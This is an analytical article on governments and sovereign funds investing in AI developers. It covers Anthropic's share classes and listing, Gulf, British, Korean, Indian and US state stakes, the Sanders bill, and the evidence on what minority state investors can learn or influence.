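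Another argument for Anthropic taking Gulf money is that any it turned away might have gone to a Chinese developer. The US government has wanted sovereign funds to invest in American companies rather than in those of adversaries such as China. Jared Cohen of Goldman Sachs calls the Gulf countries "geopolitical swing states" because they have so much capital and are willing to invest it anywhere. But the money would more likely have gone to an American rival, since MGX had been an OpenAI shareholder since 2024.

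### How Anthropic's share classes limit investors

The Gulf funds can have little influence at Anthropic through voting. The company has five classes of shares. Class A, the kind the public buys, carries one vote per share and a claim on the company's value. Amazon, Google and a public benefit fund hold Class N shares, which carry the same claim but no vote, and become Class A when the holder sells them. The other three classes have no economic value and exist only to distribute control.

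The most important share class is the founders' Class F, which keeps 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters however many new Class A shares Anthropic issues. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the investors, elects most of the board through Class T. Employees hold Class E, which carries votes on certain special matters. The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to thezvi, but outside investors have no comparable power.

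The press reports of the prospectus contain enough figures to estimate what a state fund's vote is worth. Amazon's 1.92 billion Class N shares are 33.9 percent of that class, so Class N has about 5.7 billion shares, which leaves 7.4 billion in Class A. If GIC's 181 million shares are all Class A, they make up 2.4 percent of the class. But Class A holders share only the 49.9 percent of votes that the Class F share leaves over, so GIC has:

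0.024 × 0.499 = 0.012, or 1.2 percent of the votes

If GIC's shares were Class N, it would have none.

The seven founders have more than 50.1 percent of the votes, because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares, which together add roughly 11 percentage points. If MGX, Qatar, GIC, Temasek and every other outside shareholder voted together on an ordinary matter, they would have less than 40 percent. DeepSeek's founder achieved much the same result by requiring his investors to buy into partnerships that he controls.

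The Class F share lapses once enough founders have left, and Class E lapses with it. The trust would still elect most of the board, but GIC's share of the ordinary vote would double to about 2.4 percent if nothing else changed. The share classes govern only voting. Amazon and Google have no vote through their shares, but Anthropic depends on both for computing power.

Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026 and amended in November, lists no state fund among the company's large shareholders. Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are the only two it discloses, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. The prospectus does not name investors with less than 5 percent unless they were selling shares in the offering. Five percent was worth about $54 billion at the listing price, so a government could have held more than three times GIC's stake without being named.

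### What a stock-market listing changes

Two of the three laboratories are now publicly traded. SpaceX, which includes xAI, listed in June 2026 and raised $75 billion. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, after selling shares at $83 each, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. OpenAI is still private. It filed confidential listing papers in June, and its finance chief told staff in August that it would be a public company in 2027. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said going public at that point would be "ill-advised".

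Private investors normally hold preferred shares, which come with contractual rights such as getting their money back first if the company is sold. Some also negotiate vetoes or access to internal accounts. When the company goes public, preferred shares usually convert into ordinary ones and most of these rights end. A state fund with a veto would typically lose it then, and its stake would become more passive but easy to sell.

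Large holders usually agree not to sell their shares for some months after a listing. Amazon, for example, must hold its shares for between six months and a year. No state fund seems to have sold in the listing itself, because the roughly 23 million existing shares on offer came from Anthropic's seven founders, according to WGCU. GIC intends to stay invested. Its stake rose from about $15 billion to $17.6 billion by the close of the first day of trading, when the share price was $97.17.

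A listed company also loses the power to choose its shareholders. Anthropic could turn Saudi Arabia away in 2024 because it decided who took part in its funding rounds. Since November 19, PIF has been able to buy Class A shares through a broker, subject to American disclosure and security rules. It would get an ordinary vote, but no board seat or private information. A purchase on the open market therefore raises much less security concern about access or influence than a place in a private round would have, but Anthropic can no longer prevent the Saudi state from profiting from an investment in the company.

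Access to the stock market also reduces a company's dependence on any one government. Anthropic raised $81 billion from the public in a single offering. OpenAI did not have that option in the same weeks, and it accepted a lower valuation in a round whose largest investor was expected to be a UAE group.

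## What changes when a government invests in AI companies it also regulates?

Singapore can make or lose money on Anthropic, but it has little power over how the company operates in America. A government that buys into its own country's AI companies can also license them, restrict their exports and buy their products. Chinese cities have combined these roles for years. In 2025 and 2026, Britain, South Korea, India and the United States put public money into domestic AI or chip companies in return for shares or a right to shares later.

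### Britain, South Korea and India

Britain invests through two funds. The Sovereign AI Fund works like a venture capital firm for young AI companies, and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund backs technologies with both civilian and military uses. In August 2026 the Sovereign AI Fund made its fifth share purchase, in OLIX, a London chip designer worth more than $1 billion. By then it had backed 11 startups, including those that received only non-equity help such as access to computing power, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026). The fund expects a company to have its founders, leadership, headquarters or much of its staff in Britain, a looser condition than the local quotas of Chinese guidance funds.

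The two funds made their first joint investment in November, in Agon, a London company that builds simulated battlefields for training and testing military AI. They joined several private venture firms in a $70 million round that valued Agon at $450 million, as the government announced in *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). Investors in the round bought at most 16 percent of the company, so the two funds together own less than that. A large order from the British military would raise the value of the government's shares. The government also gave the Sovereign AI Fund another £140 million in its Budget.

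South Korea's National Growth Fund is far larger, at 150 trillion won (about $112 billion) over five years, half from the state and half from private investors. 유 (2026), in *국민성장펀드가 찍은 AI 3총사···'서비스' 아닌 '인프라'에 베팅*, reported in June that the fund had put 560 billion won into Upstage, which develops AI models, and 250 billion and 800 billion into the AI chip designers Rebellions and FuriosaAI, respectively. Korean industry analysts see the three investments, which total about $1.2 billion, as a bet on the technology underneath AI services, partly to reduce the country's dependence on Nvidia.

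By the end of November the fund had provided more than 8 trillion won to AI-related companies, and it plans to invest over 10 trillion in 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Public Growth Fund to invest over 10 trillion won in AI-related sectors*. These totals include financial support other than share purchases, and the 2027 plan counts batteries and biotechnology as AI-related. The plan came from the Financial Services Commission, which regulates South Korea's financial companies, so a bank may find it hard to refuse when the commission is looking for private money.

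India has made a much smaller investment on unusual terms. Its IndiaAI Mission, a government programme, is putting $21 million into Soket AI, a startup that develops language models and has no revenue yet. That is 78 percent of a $27 million seed round, Mint reported. The government gets no shares until Soket's next priced round, when the investment converts into shares at a set discount.

Soket is discussing a funding round of $250 million to $300 million. If investors valued it at $1.5 billion, as they valued another Indian developer, Sarvam AI, in June, a 20 percent discount would turn the government's $21 million into shares worth about $26 million, or 1.75 percent of the company. At a valuation of $600 million, the government would own 4.4 percent. The government is therefore taking most of the early risk for what may be a very small stake. It is also Soket's main source of computing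 power. Computing accounted for 92 percent of the 177 crore rupees in support that the government had approved by February.

### Intel as the American precedent

The United States has no AI fund. It has bought shares through separate deals, the largest of them with the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government used $8.87 billion in grants that it had awarded Intel but not yet paid to buy 433.3 million shares, at an average of $20.47 each. The grants came from the CHIPS Act, a law that subsidises chip factories, and a related defence programme. Intel gave up a 9.9 percent stake, but the deal also freed it from most of its obligations under the main grant agreement.

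Intel announced that the government's holding would be passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. However, Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to the American securities regulator, shows that the Commerce Department must vote as Intel's board recommends except on matters that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. About 159 million of the shares are in escrow until Intel receives the defence money. If some of that money never arrives, the government still gets half of the corresponding shares for nothing.

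The government also holds warrants to buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent. By late October 2026 the government's existing stake was worth about $41 billion, or roughly $95 a share. At that price, using the warrants would transfer about $18 billion from Intel's other shareholders to the government. Intel is free to sell its foundry, but this penalty has much the same effect as a government veto.

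An Intel shareholder is challenging in court how the government got its shares in the company. President Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign, and announced the deal days later. The shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued Tan, the board and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in March 2026, according to The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026) reports that Paisner calls the deal an extortionate seizure and that the Commerce Department moved the case to federal court in April.

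Board papers from the case support part of his account. They record a Commerce Department lawyer warning Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", as Primack (2026) reported in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*. The finance chief also heard that refusal would "have consequences" and that the board should consider how the administration could help Intel, including with customers. These notes are Intel's own, and the full minutes remain sealed at its request.

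| Country | Instrument | Size | What the state gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Sovereign AI Fund and National Security Strategic Investment Fund | £140 million in new money for the Sovereign AI Fund | Shares, bought alongside private venture firms |
| South Korea | National Growth Fund | 150 trillion won over five years, half of it private | Shares in some companies; other financing for others |
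| India | IndiaAI Mission | $21 million for Soket AI | Shares later, at a discount to the next round's price |
| United States | Separate deal with Intel | $8.9 billion in converted grants | 9.9 percent, voting with the board, plus warrants |

Intel was the largest of many American deals. The administration had announced 43 by late October 2026, worth around $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Trump has since raised the idea of a stake in Nvidia. But Nvidia has no comparable grants for the government to convert into shares, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*, so the government would have to acquire a stake another way.

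### OpenAI's offer of 5 percent

OpenAI has proposed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares. Sam Altman first suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025. The Financial Times reported the 5 percent figure in July 2026, when a stake of that size was worth $42.6 billion (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*). At OpenAI's autumn valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would be worth $62.5 billion.

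Altman also wants other leading American developers, such as Anthropic, Google and Meta, to give up 5 percent each. A government investment fund would hold all the shares. The plan is modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. If the new fund paid out 5 percent of its value each year, OpenAI's contribution would come to about $9 per American. The plan would probably need an act of Congress, according to Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*.

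The proposal has not got far. None of the other developers has publicly agreed, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. White House officials disagree about where any shares should go. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to put them into investment accounts for children, while Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. When TIME asked Trump in the autumn whether the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

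### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders published a much more radical plan in June 2026, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts would pay a tax in newly issued shares until the Treasury held half of each company. Later share issues would trigger the same tax, so they could not dilute the government's half. The bill covers data centres, AI chips and advanced robots as well as models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. A company with other lines of business would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days.

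A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would appoint its members from lists supplied by congressional leaders and could remove them only for misconduct or neglect. No more than four could belong to the same party. The commission would also elect as many directors to each board as its votes allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of shareholders' profits.

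The tax applies to each class of shares separately, which matters for a company like Anthropic, whose founders keep control through a special class. Read literally, the tax would require Anthropic to issue a second Class F share, and the Treasury would hold half of the founders' votes and half of the trust's power to elect directors. Half of the votes is enough to block any decision that needs a majority, but not to pass one. That fits Sanders's stated aim of letting the public "stand up and say no" (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

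The fund's payments look harder to deliver. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5 percent, or $350 billion, a year, which is about $1,000 per person. Since the fund could not sell its shares, this money would have to come from dividends. The government would own only half of each company, so the companies would have to pay all their shareholders a total of about $700 billion a year. Sanders has acknowledged that many of the companies make no profit.

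When Sanders released the bill's text, Roll Call reported that it was unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but the bill expires with the old Congress in January 2027. Sanders would have to reintroduce it and win over either Trump or enough Republicans to override a veto.

### What the public could gain

Supporters argue first that ordinary people should share in the gains from AI. These gains can be large, but they can also shrink quickly. The government paid $8.9 billion for its Intel shares, which were worth $41 billion fourteen months later, down from a peak of $61 billion.

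A government could instead collect its share through taxes. Dario Amodei has suggested taxing the relevant companies or raising the tax on capital gains, and using the money to support people who lose their livelihoods to AI. Unlike a tax on profits, shares let the government benefit as soon as a company's value rises. A company that spends everything it earns on computing may pay little tax for years while its value rises by hundreds of billions of dollars. To spend that gain, however, the government must sell shares or receive dividends. The Sanders bill rules out selling, and few developers can yet afford to pay dividends.

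Public investment can also supply capital that domestic companies could not otherwise raise. This argument is strong for Soket, which had no revenue and got most of its seed money from the state. It hardly applies to the leading American laboratories, which have raised over $100 billion from private investors. A donated stake like the one OpenAI proposes would bring the company no money.

Owning a stake does not automatically give the state inside knowledge of a powerful technology, though some supporters hope it would. The Intel deal, for example, gives the government no information rights. Governments can also get such knowledge without buying shares. In September 2026 several American AI companies signed a voluntary agreement with the administration on internal controls, outside audits and security.

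### The regulator's conflict of interest

A government that owns shares in a company loses money when it enforces a rule that hurts the company. Even without shares, the US Treasury already loses 21 cents in tax for each dollar of profit that a rule costs a company paying the full federal rate. A 5 percent stake in after-tax profit would raise that loss to about 25 cents, and a 50 percent stake would raise it to about 60. OpenAI's offer would therefore change the government's financial incentive only slightly, while the Sanders bill would change it a great deal.

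Officials also respond to political incentives. Few voters notice when one company pays less tax, but share prices are public every day, and Trump regularly boasts of Intel's gains. A president who has taken credit for a rising share price has a reason to avoid a ruling that would lower it, even if the government owns only a few percent of the company.

Shares also differ from taxes because a government can own part of one company and nothing of its rival. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams. In June 2026 an export control order led Anthropic to switch off its most advanced models until it had satisfied officials that they were safe. OpenAI was offering the government shares at about the same time. If the government had already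 owned 5 percent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, it would have profited from customers switching to OpenAI, and nobody could have been sure that the order was only about safety.

The government also knows about its own decisions before other investors do. Trump told CNBC in November that he would have "loved" to take a stake in Nvidia but worried about accusations of insider trading. The worry is reasonable, because his administration decides which chips Nvidia may sell abroad. The same problem would arise with a stake in a developer whose models need export approval.

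Political pressure on products is a further risk. Sanders would welcome some of it because he wants the commission's directors to be able to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses. Other governments might use the same board seats to change how a chatbot answers questions about the president. Governments can also apply pressure without owning shares. Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive when the state owned none of the company, and grants that Intel had not yet received gave him leverage over the board.

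Intel is only a partial test of the conflict-of-interest argument. The board papers suggest that officials were ready to help Intel find customers in return for the shares, which is favouritism. But the papers date from before the purchase, so they cannot show whether owning the shares has made regulators gentler. Governments also tend to buy into companies they already want to protect, so gentler treatment after a purchase may not be a result of it. A good test would compare how one regulator treats state-owned and private companies under the same rules, before and after the state invests. Electricity, water and banking are better places to look than AI, because they have had state shareholders for much longer.

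The rescues after the 2008 financial crisis show one way to limit the problem. According to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*, the American government took large stakes in General Motors, Chrysler and the insurer AIG, planned to sell them once the companies recovered, and did so. Its newer stakes are long-term strategic holdings. Congress authorised the main bank rescue programme, whereas the current administration has bought its shares without new legislation. Democrats in Congress complain that the administration has too few safeguards to keep these holdings from influencing permits and other regulatory decisions.

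### Can better terms remove the conflict?

The usual reply to these objections is that the government could hold non-voting shares, but this deals with only one of them. The government could not vote to change a company's products or replace its managers, but it would still lose money whenever the share price fell, and it would keep all its powers as a regulator.

Because the government normally votes with Intel's board, the board can count on almost a tenth of the votes, which makes it harder for other shareholders to remove bad directors. Intel warned investors of this in its filing. It also warned that having the government as a shareholder could deter possible partners and bring extra regulation abroad, where Intel made 76 percent of its sales in 2024. An American AI developer with many foreign customers would face a similar risk if the government took a stake in it.

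An independent manager could keep the shares away from the officials who write the rules. For this to work, the manager needs a narrow task, such as earning a good return, and protection from dismissal. The commission in the Sanders bill would have that protection, but its task would be very broad. It would own half of every large AI company and pursue the same goals on each board. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but in *An End to AI Competition* the American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the directors share a mandate. The think tank notes that American antitrust law already bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competing companies because of the same risk of coordination.

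Altman's plan for equal stakes in every leading developer would reduce favouritism among them, because the government would be less affected when a customer moved from one to another. But the government would still have a reason to protect all of them from smaller or foreign competitors. A cap on the size of each stake would help more. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, may own no more than 10 percent of any listed company. Bessent's idea of children's accounts would go further by giving the shares to citizens. The government itself would then have no money at stake, although a president might still worry about the savings of millions of families.

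### Public money in a private fund

Governments already use independent managers when they invest through ordinary private funds. For example, Intrepid Growth Partners, an AI investment firm with offices in Toronto and London, closed its first fund at $525 million in September 2026. The fund has more than 80 limited partners. Those it named included five state-linked investors: Temasek of Singapore, Abu Dhabi Investment Council, the British Business Bank, and two Canadian state corporations, Export Development Canada and the Business Development Bank of Canada (Stanciuc 2026, *Intrepid Growth Partners closes $525m AI fund backed by state money*).

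Intrepid's nine companies include PhysicsX in London and StackAdapt in Toronto. Singapore and Abu Dhabi therefore indirectly own a small part of PhysicsX, and Britain indirectly owns a small part of StackAdapt. If a state investor had supplied $50 million and the fund bought 10 percent of a startup, that state would indirectly own just under 1 percent of the startup.

The conflict of interest is much weaker with Intrepid than with Intel. The states are only limited partners in the fund, and a British regulator would gain almost nothing by favouring a company in which the state owned a fraction of a percent. Ministers can still treat such a fund as a national project. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and his British counterpart, Kanishka Narayan, both made statements for Intrepid's launch. Solomon presented the fund as a way to turn Canadian research into global companies, although its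 managers are free to invest Canadian public money in London.

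## What can a state investor learn or influence through a minority stake?

Singapore's 1 percent of Anthropic and Abu Dhabi's small holding in OpenAI cannot decide a shareholder vote. A small shareholder can still matter if it sees information that outsiders don't, if the company will need more money from it, or if its government has some other power over the company or its regulators. The evidence ranges from a statistical study of several thousand startups to mere suspicion, and very little of it comes from frontier model developers.

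### Access to technical information

An investor with a board seat, an observer seat or information rights can read a startup's technical plans. An investor without them may still learn a good deal as a customer or partner. A government that owns the investor could pass this information to companies at home.

The best evidence that foreign investors learn this way concerns corporations. In *Fencing off Silicon Valley*, Akcigit, Ates and colleagues (2020) combined records of venture deals with American patent data and identified 344 foreign corporations from 32 countries that invested in 3,560 American startups between 1976 and 2015. Japanese companies supplied about a quarter of the money. China's share was small but rising fast at the end of the period.

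The researchers compared patenting across technology classes, the categories the patent office uses to sort inventions. For example, if a Japanese company bought shares in an American startup that held patents on battery electrodes, they would compare Japan's later patenting in that class with its patenting in a class where it had a similar record over the previous five years but had never invested in an American startup. If the investment transferred knowledge to Japan, Japan should then patent more in the battery class.

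Investing countries did pull ahead, both in new patents and in citations, the references that a patent makes to earlier inventions:

| Technology classes | Extra patents | Extra citations |
|---|---|---|
| All classes | 17.1% | 31.3% |
| Classes that draw heavily on academic research | 23.3% | 47.7% |
| Other classes | 10.6% | 14.5% |

The gap appeared only after the investment. The investing corporations themselves became almost twice as likely to cite the startup's patents in any given year. For Chinese investors, patents rose 49 percent, compared with 19 percent for all countries by the same method, though the Chinese deals were few and recent.

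Akcigit, Ates and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-border venture capital and reverse technology flows*, call these results correlations. A corporation may invest in a startup because it has already decided to enter the field, in which case the extra patents would have come anyway. The researchers partly address this objection by comparing the investing country with one that made no investment in the same class, and they find similar results. A harder problem is that patents are public, so a citation shows that somebody knew about a published invention but not that an investor obtained a secret.

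Evidence from individual cases is also mixed. The researchers cite two cases from a 2022 US Defense Department report. Skyline Software Systems, a Virginia mapping company that the US Army had funded, took money from a Beijing company in 2013, and its Chinese partner now displays Skyline's technology on its website under a military heading. LumosTech, which makes a sleep mask and had American military funding, took money from a venture firm that belongs to a state-owned conglomerate in Suzhou. LumosTech is the one with the state investor, but the account of its case describes no transfer of technology.

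A takeover can expose far more than a minority stake. *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews* (Swift and Soh, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Fosun gained access to personal details of tens of thousands of American intelligence officials when it bought the insurer Wright USA in 2015. The paper does not report any misuse of the data. Because Fosun owned the whole company, the case is weak evidence of what a 1 percent holder can see.

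### How far the result applies to sovereign funds

The corporations in the study have engineers who work in the startup's field and can use what they learn, whereas GIC has no product to improve. The main estimates also pool all corporate investors, with or without a board seat, so they don't isolate how much a passive holder learns. Patent citations are a poor measure of how secrets spread in AI, because a laboratory that keeps its training methods confidential has no patents on them to cite.

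Financial investors may still bring some knowledge home. Qiu's *Venture Capital Networks and Cross-Border Startup Knowledge Spillovers* examines the first investment by an American venture firm in each of a group of foreign startups. After the investment, Americans were 18 percent more likely to cite patents the startup already held, while citations from other countries did not change. The increase came mostly from American startups with close ties to the venture firm through earlier joint deals. So an investor without a laboratory can spread knowledge through the other companies it backs, although the knowledge in this study was already public.

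G42, one of MGX's founders, develops its own AI systems and has the same chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon. MGX therefore resembles the corporate investors in the study more than GIC does. There is a plausible risk that MGX will pass a laboratory's information to G42, but no public record shows that it has.

A company can limit what a state investor learns by selling it shares without information rights. Since 2018, American security reviewers have also been able to examine minority stakes that come with access to certain technology. Neither measure covers other ways to get technology, such as hiring researchers, which Akcigit and colleagues did not study. A state that wanted a laboratory's trained model would probably have a better chance of getting it through a cyberattack than through a 1 percent stake.

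### Votes and vetoes

A state investor with a minority stake can influence a company through its votes when the other shareholders disagree, or through a contractual veto, whatever the size of its stake. Founders have largely prevented outside investors from using votes this way at Anthropic, through its share classes, and at DeepSeek, through the partnerships that hold most outside investors' shares. There is no public record of a state shareholder blocking a decision at any leading model developer, but contractual vetoes are harder to rule out because investment contracts are usually private.

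Cerebras, a Californian company that designs very large AI chips, shows how a state-linked investor can own part of a company without having votes. Its three classes of shares carry twenty votes, one vote and none (Cerebras 2026). G42, the state-linked investor, paid $40 million in 2021 for about 1 percent of the company and later moved into non-voting shares, according to the website TrendFlows. The date of that move is uncertain, because Cerebras's filing lists no non-voting shares at the end of 2025 and 3.7 million issued after that.

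If G42 had instead kept 1 percent of the company in twenty-vote shares, it would have had about 1.2 percent of the votes after the listing, so it lost very little by giving up those votes. However, a security review of G42's investment delayed Cerebras's stock market listing. The company filed to list in September 2024 and went public in May 2026.

Non-voting shares also protect a company only if it knows who the investor is. In 2016 Canyon Bridge, an investment firm in California, offered $1.3 billion for the chipmaker Lattice Semiconductor. Swift and Soh write that all the money came from China's State Council. President Trump blocked the purchase in 2017. This was another full takeover, but a hidden state investor could buy a minority stake in the same way.

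### Dependence on the next cheque

A company that expects to need more money has a reason to please its most recent investors. Akcigit and colleagues describe how this dependence ended in a change of control at Kateeva, a startup founded by MIT researchers that made equipment for producing display screens. After American venture firms lost patience with it, Kateeva raised $88 million in 2016, mostly from Chinese investors. Two of the lead investors were also its customers, and one of them was BOE, the display maker that Hefei had financed in 2008.

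Kateeva planned to list in New York but withdrew in 2018. In late 2019 it was close to bankruptcy and borrowed $15 million from a Chinese finance firm. The loan gave Chinese investors control of the board, which the earlier $88 million had not. Layoffs followed, and most of the original executives left. The harm to the company's founders and staff is documented, but the account does not identify the lender as a state body, and any lender with the same terms could have done the same.

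G42's influence over Cerebras came mainly from its purchases. In 2022 Cerebras lost $177.7 million on revenue of $24.6 million, none of it from G42. In 2023 G42 supplied $65.1 million of Cerebras's $78.7 million in revenue, or 83 percent, according to company filings reported by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). Although G42 held only about 1 percent of the shares, it could have crippled Cerebras by cancelling its orders. Nothing published suggests that G42 threatened to do so, and the orders probably kept the company in business.

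A company can protect itself by finding other customers and investors before it needs them. Cerebras's revenue reached $510 million in 2025, and OpenAI became a customer with the right to acquire up to 33.4 million non-voting shares. Dario Amodei plans to refuse any later conditions from Gulf investors, which is much easier for a cash-rich company than for one in Kateeva's position.

### Data centres and chips

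A laboratory needs land and electricity as well as money, and a government can offer all three. It could make its next investment conditional on the laboratory putting a data centre in the government's own country. In a dispute, the government could then cut off the power or seize the machines and any models stored on them. Amodei had this kind of risk in mind when he opposed large training clusters in the Gulf but accepted Gulf investment.

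The order of events at OpenAI is consistent with this account but does not prove it. MGX bought its first shares in October 2024, and the American and Emirati governments announced plans for the Abu Dhabi campus seven months later. But the UAE was offering enough electricity that OpenAI would have been interested whoever its shareholders were. The first supercomputer that Cerebras built with G42, in July 2023, was in Santa Clara, California. Cerebras has since planned one in Abu Dhabi.

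Washington has had the stronger position in the supply of chips. A Commerce Department rule of July 2026 lets G42 buy the most advanced American chips without a licence, but only until April 2027. By then, G42 must have become an American company or won a renewal, as EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reported. It is unclear what becoming American would involve, and export control experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a condition.

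G42 has discussed selling a majority stake to American companies, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. Microsoft already holds a $1.5 billion minority stake in G42 and a board seat. If a minority stake gives anyone insight into a foreign AI programme in this case, it is more likely to be Microsoft than G42.

Export licences are therefore a real safeguard against a host government that wants more chips, but a weaker one against a government that already has them, because the machines will be in its territory whatever Washington later decides.

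### What a product says and whom it serves

A state shareholder might ask a developer to soften a chatbot's answers about its government, or to refuse service to dissidents or to a rival country. There is no documented case of this at a frontier developer in which a government holds a minority stake. In China, the government can already use its regulatory powers to demand such changes.

State investment has influenced whom a company serves. After the city of Hangzhou invested in Zhipu, the company promised to serve businesses around the city. This is ordinary regional policy, and neither side hid it.

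The nearest case involving an American platform is TikTok. MGX acquired 15 percent of the app's American business in January 2026, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff. The report counts the purchase as a benefit to the UAE but cites no change in what TikTok shows its users. It also notes that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, once ran a social media app that American intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool. The government was allegedly using that app directly, which would put it in a much stronger position than a minority shareholder.

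A commercial contract can limit whom a company sells to more firmly than a small stake does. Cerebras's agreement with OpenAI, for example, bars Cerebras from selling certain products and services to some of OpenAI's competitors. A state investor that was also a large customer could ask for similar terms. A company could publish its content rules, which would make political changes to its product easier to notice, and disclose requests from its government shareholders. Neither practice would prevent a private agreement about which customers to turn away.

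### Influence on officials: G42 and World Liberty Financial

A state investor may also try to influence the government that decides what it can buy, possibly without putting money into an AI company. The most serious allegations of this kind concern Sheikh Tahnoon's companies and World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that President Trump's family founded with the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy.

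Senate Banking Democrats cite press reports that G42 had close business ties with Huawei and the Chinese genetics company BGI, and that American intelligence officials believed China had used G42 technology to improve its missiles. In 2024 G42 removed its Huawei equipment and gave up its stake in ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. The Democratic staff also cite reporting that G42 was partly disguising its ties by moving its Chinese holdings to another investment firm.

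The staff's case rests on the order of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 16, 2025 | A company linked to Tahnoon buys 49 percent of World Liberty for $500 million |
| March 31, 2025 | CFIUS, the American committee that reviews foreign investments, clears G42's investment in Cerebras |
| May 2025 | MGX uses World Liberty's digital currency to pay for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance |
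| May 14, 2025 | The United States announces a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 |
| November 19, 2025 | The Commerce Department authorises the export of 35,000 Nvidia chips to G42 |

Citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, *UAE-linked firm bought major stake in Trump family crypto company* (Jaramillo, 2026) reports that Trump family entities received $187 million of the purchase price up front, and Witkoff family entities at least $31 million. Peng Xiao and G42's general counsel joined World Liberty's board. The staff list ten policy decisions that benefited the UAE after the deal and say these decisions raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme.

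The White House told Jaramillo that the president's assets are in a trust that his children manage and that there are no conflicts of interest. Its counsel said that Witkoff had divested from World Liberty and takes no part in official matters that could affect his finances. World Liberty confirmed the investment but said that neither man was involved in it, and called any link to decisions about chips "100% false". When asked in November 2026 about the pressure to become American, G42 pointed to its American shareholders and partners and said it would comply with all requirements.

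The payment and the policy decisions are documented, but an exchange of one for the other is not. The staff cite no instruction to CFIUS about Cerebras, and the committee's review had begun before Trump took office. Some of the ten decisions were not specific to the UAE, such as the administration's withdrawal in May 2025 of a Biden-era rule that capped chip exports to many countries. The UAE had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and it hosts American military bases, so Washington had reasons to favour it that were unrelated to cryptocurrency. In a press release, G42 (2026) reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on both AI and cryptocurrency, had described the company as a critical partner.

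The White House's answer has a weakness, because Eric Trump, one of the president's children, signed the World Liberty deal. A trust that the children manage therefore doesn't separate the president from the investor as an independent trustee would. The timing is also troubling even if nobody traded favours, because officials deciding about G42 could easily learn that its chairman had paid the president's family.

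A bank regulator has since tried to limit Tahnoon's influence inside World Liberty. In August 2026 it conditionally approved a bank for the company and collected "passivity agreements" in which several investors, including foreign ones, promised not to seek control of the bank or influence its decisions, according to CNA's *US regulator approves bank charter for Trump-backed crypto company World Liberty Financial*. Tahnoon's company had to sign one, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Minval Politika. The agreement does not affect money that the founders' families have already received.

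The remaining safeguards are ethics rules, Congress and the courts. In February 2026, two Democratic senators asked the Treasury to examine the deal's security implications. The deal has also prompted a lawsuit under the constitutional limits on payments from foreign states to American officials. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reported that it faced renewed scrutiny by late November.

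### Zhipu's blacklisting

Zhipu would be the natural example if state ownership were itself a ground for sanctions. In January 2025, the month after Zhipu took money from a Beijing state investor, the US Commerce Department put the company and its subsidiaries on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. The listing cut Zhipu off from American components.

The department said that Zhipu was advancing China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It did not cite Zhipu's ownership, though officials may have considered its shareholders privately. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. The US government reportedly considered G42 for the same list, also because of its conduct, in this case its relationships with Huawei and BGI.

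State funds kept investing in Zhipu after it was blacklisted. Hangzhou invested two months later, and Huafa Group, a state conglomerate from the southern city of Zhuhai, added 500 million yuan the same month, Reuters reported. Chinese cities were already competing for AI companies, so the sanctions may not have caused these investments. Still, a blacklisted company has fewer foreign investors to turn to, which may leave it more dependent on the state.

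### The case for small state stakes

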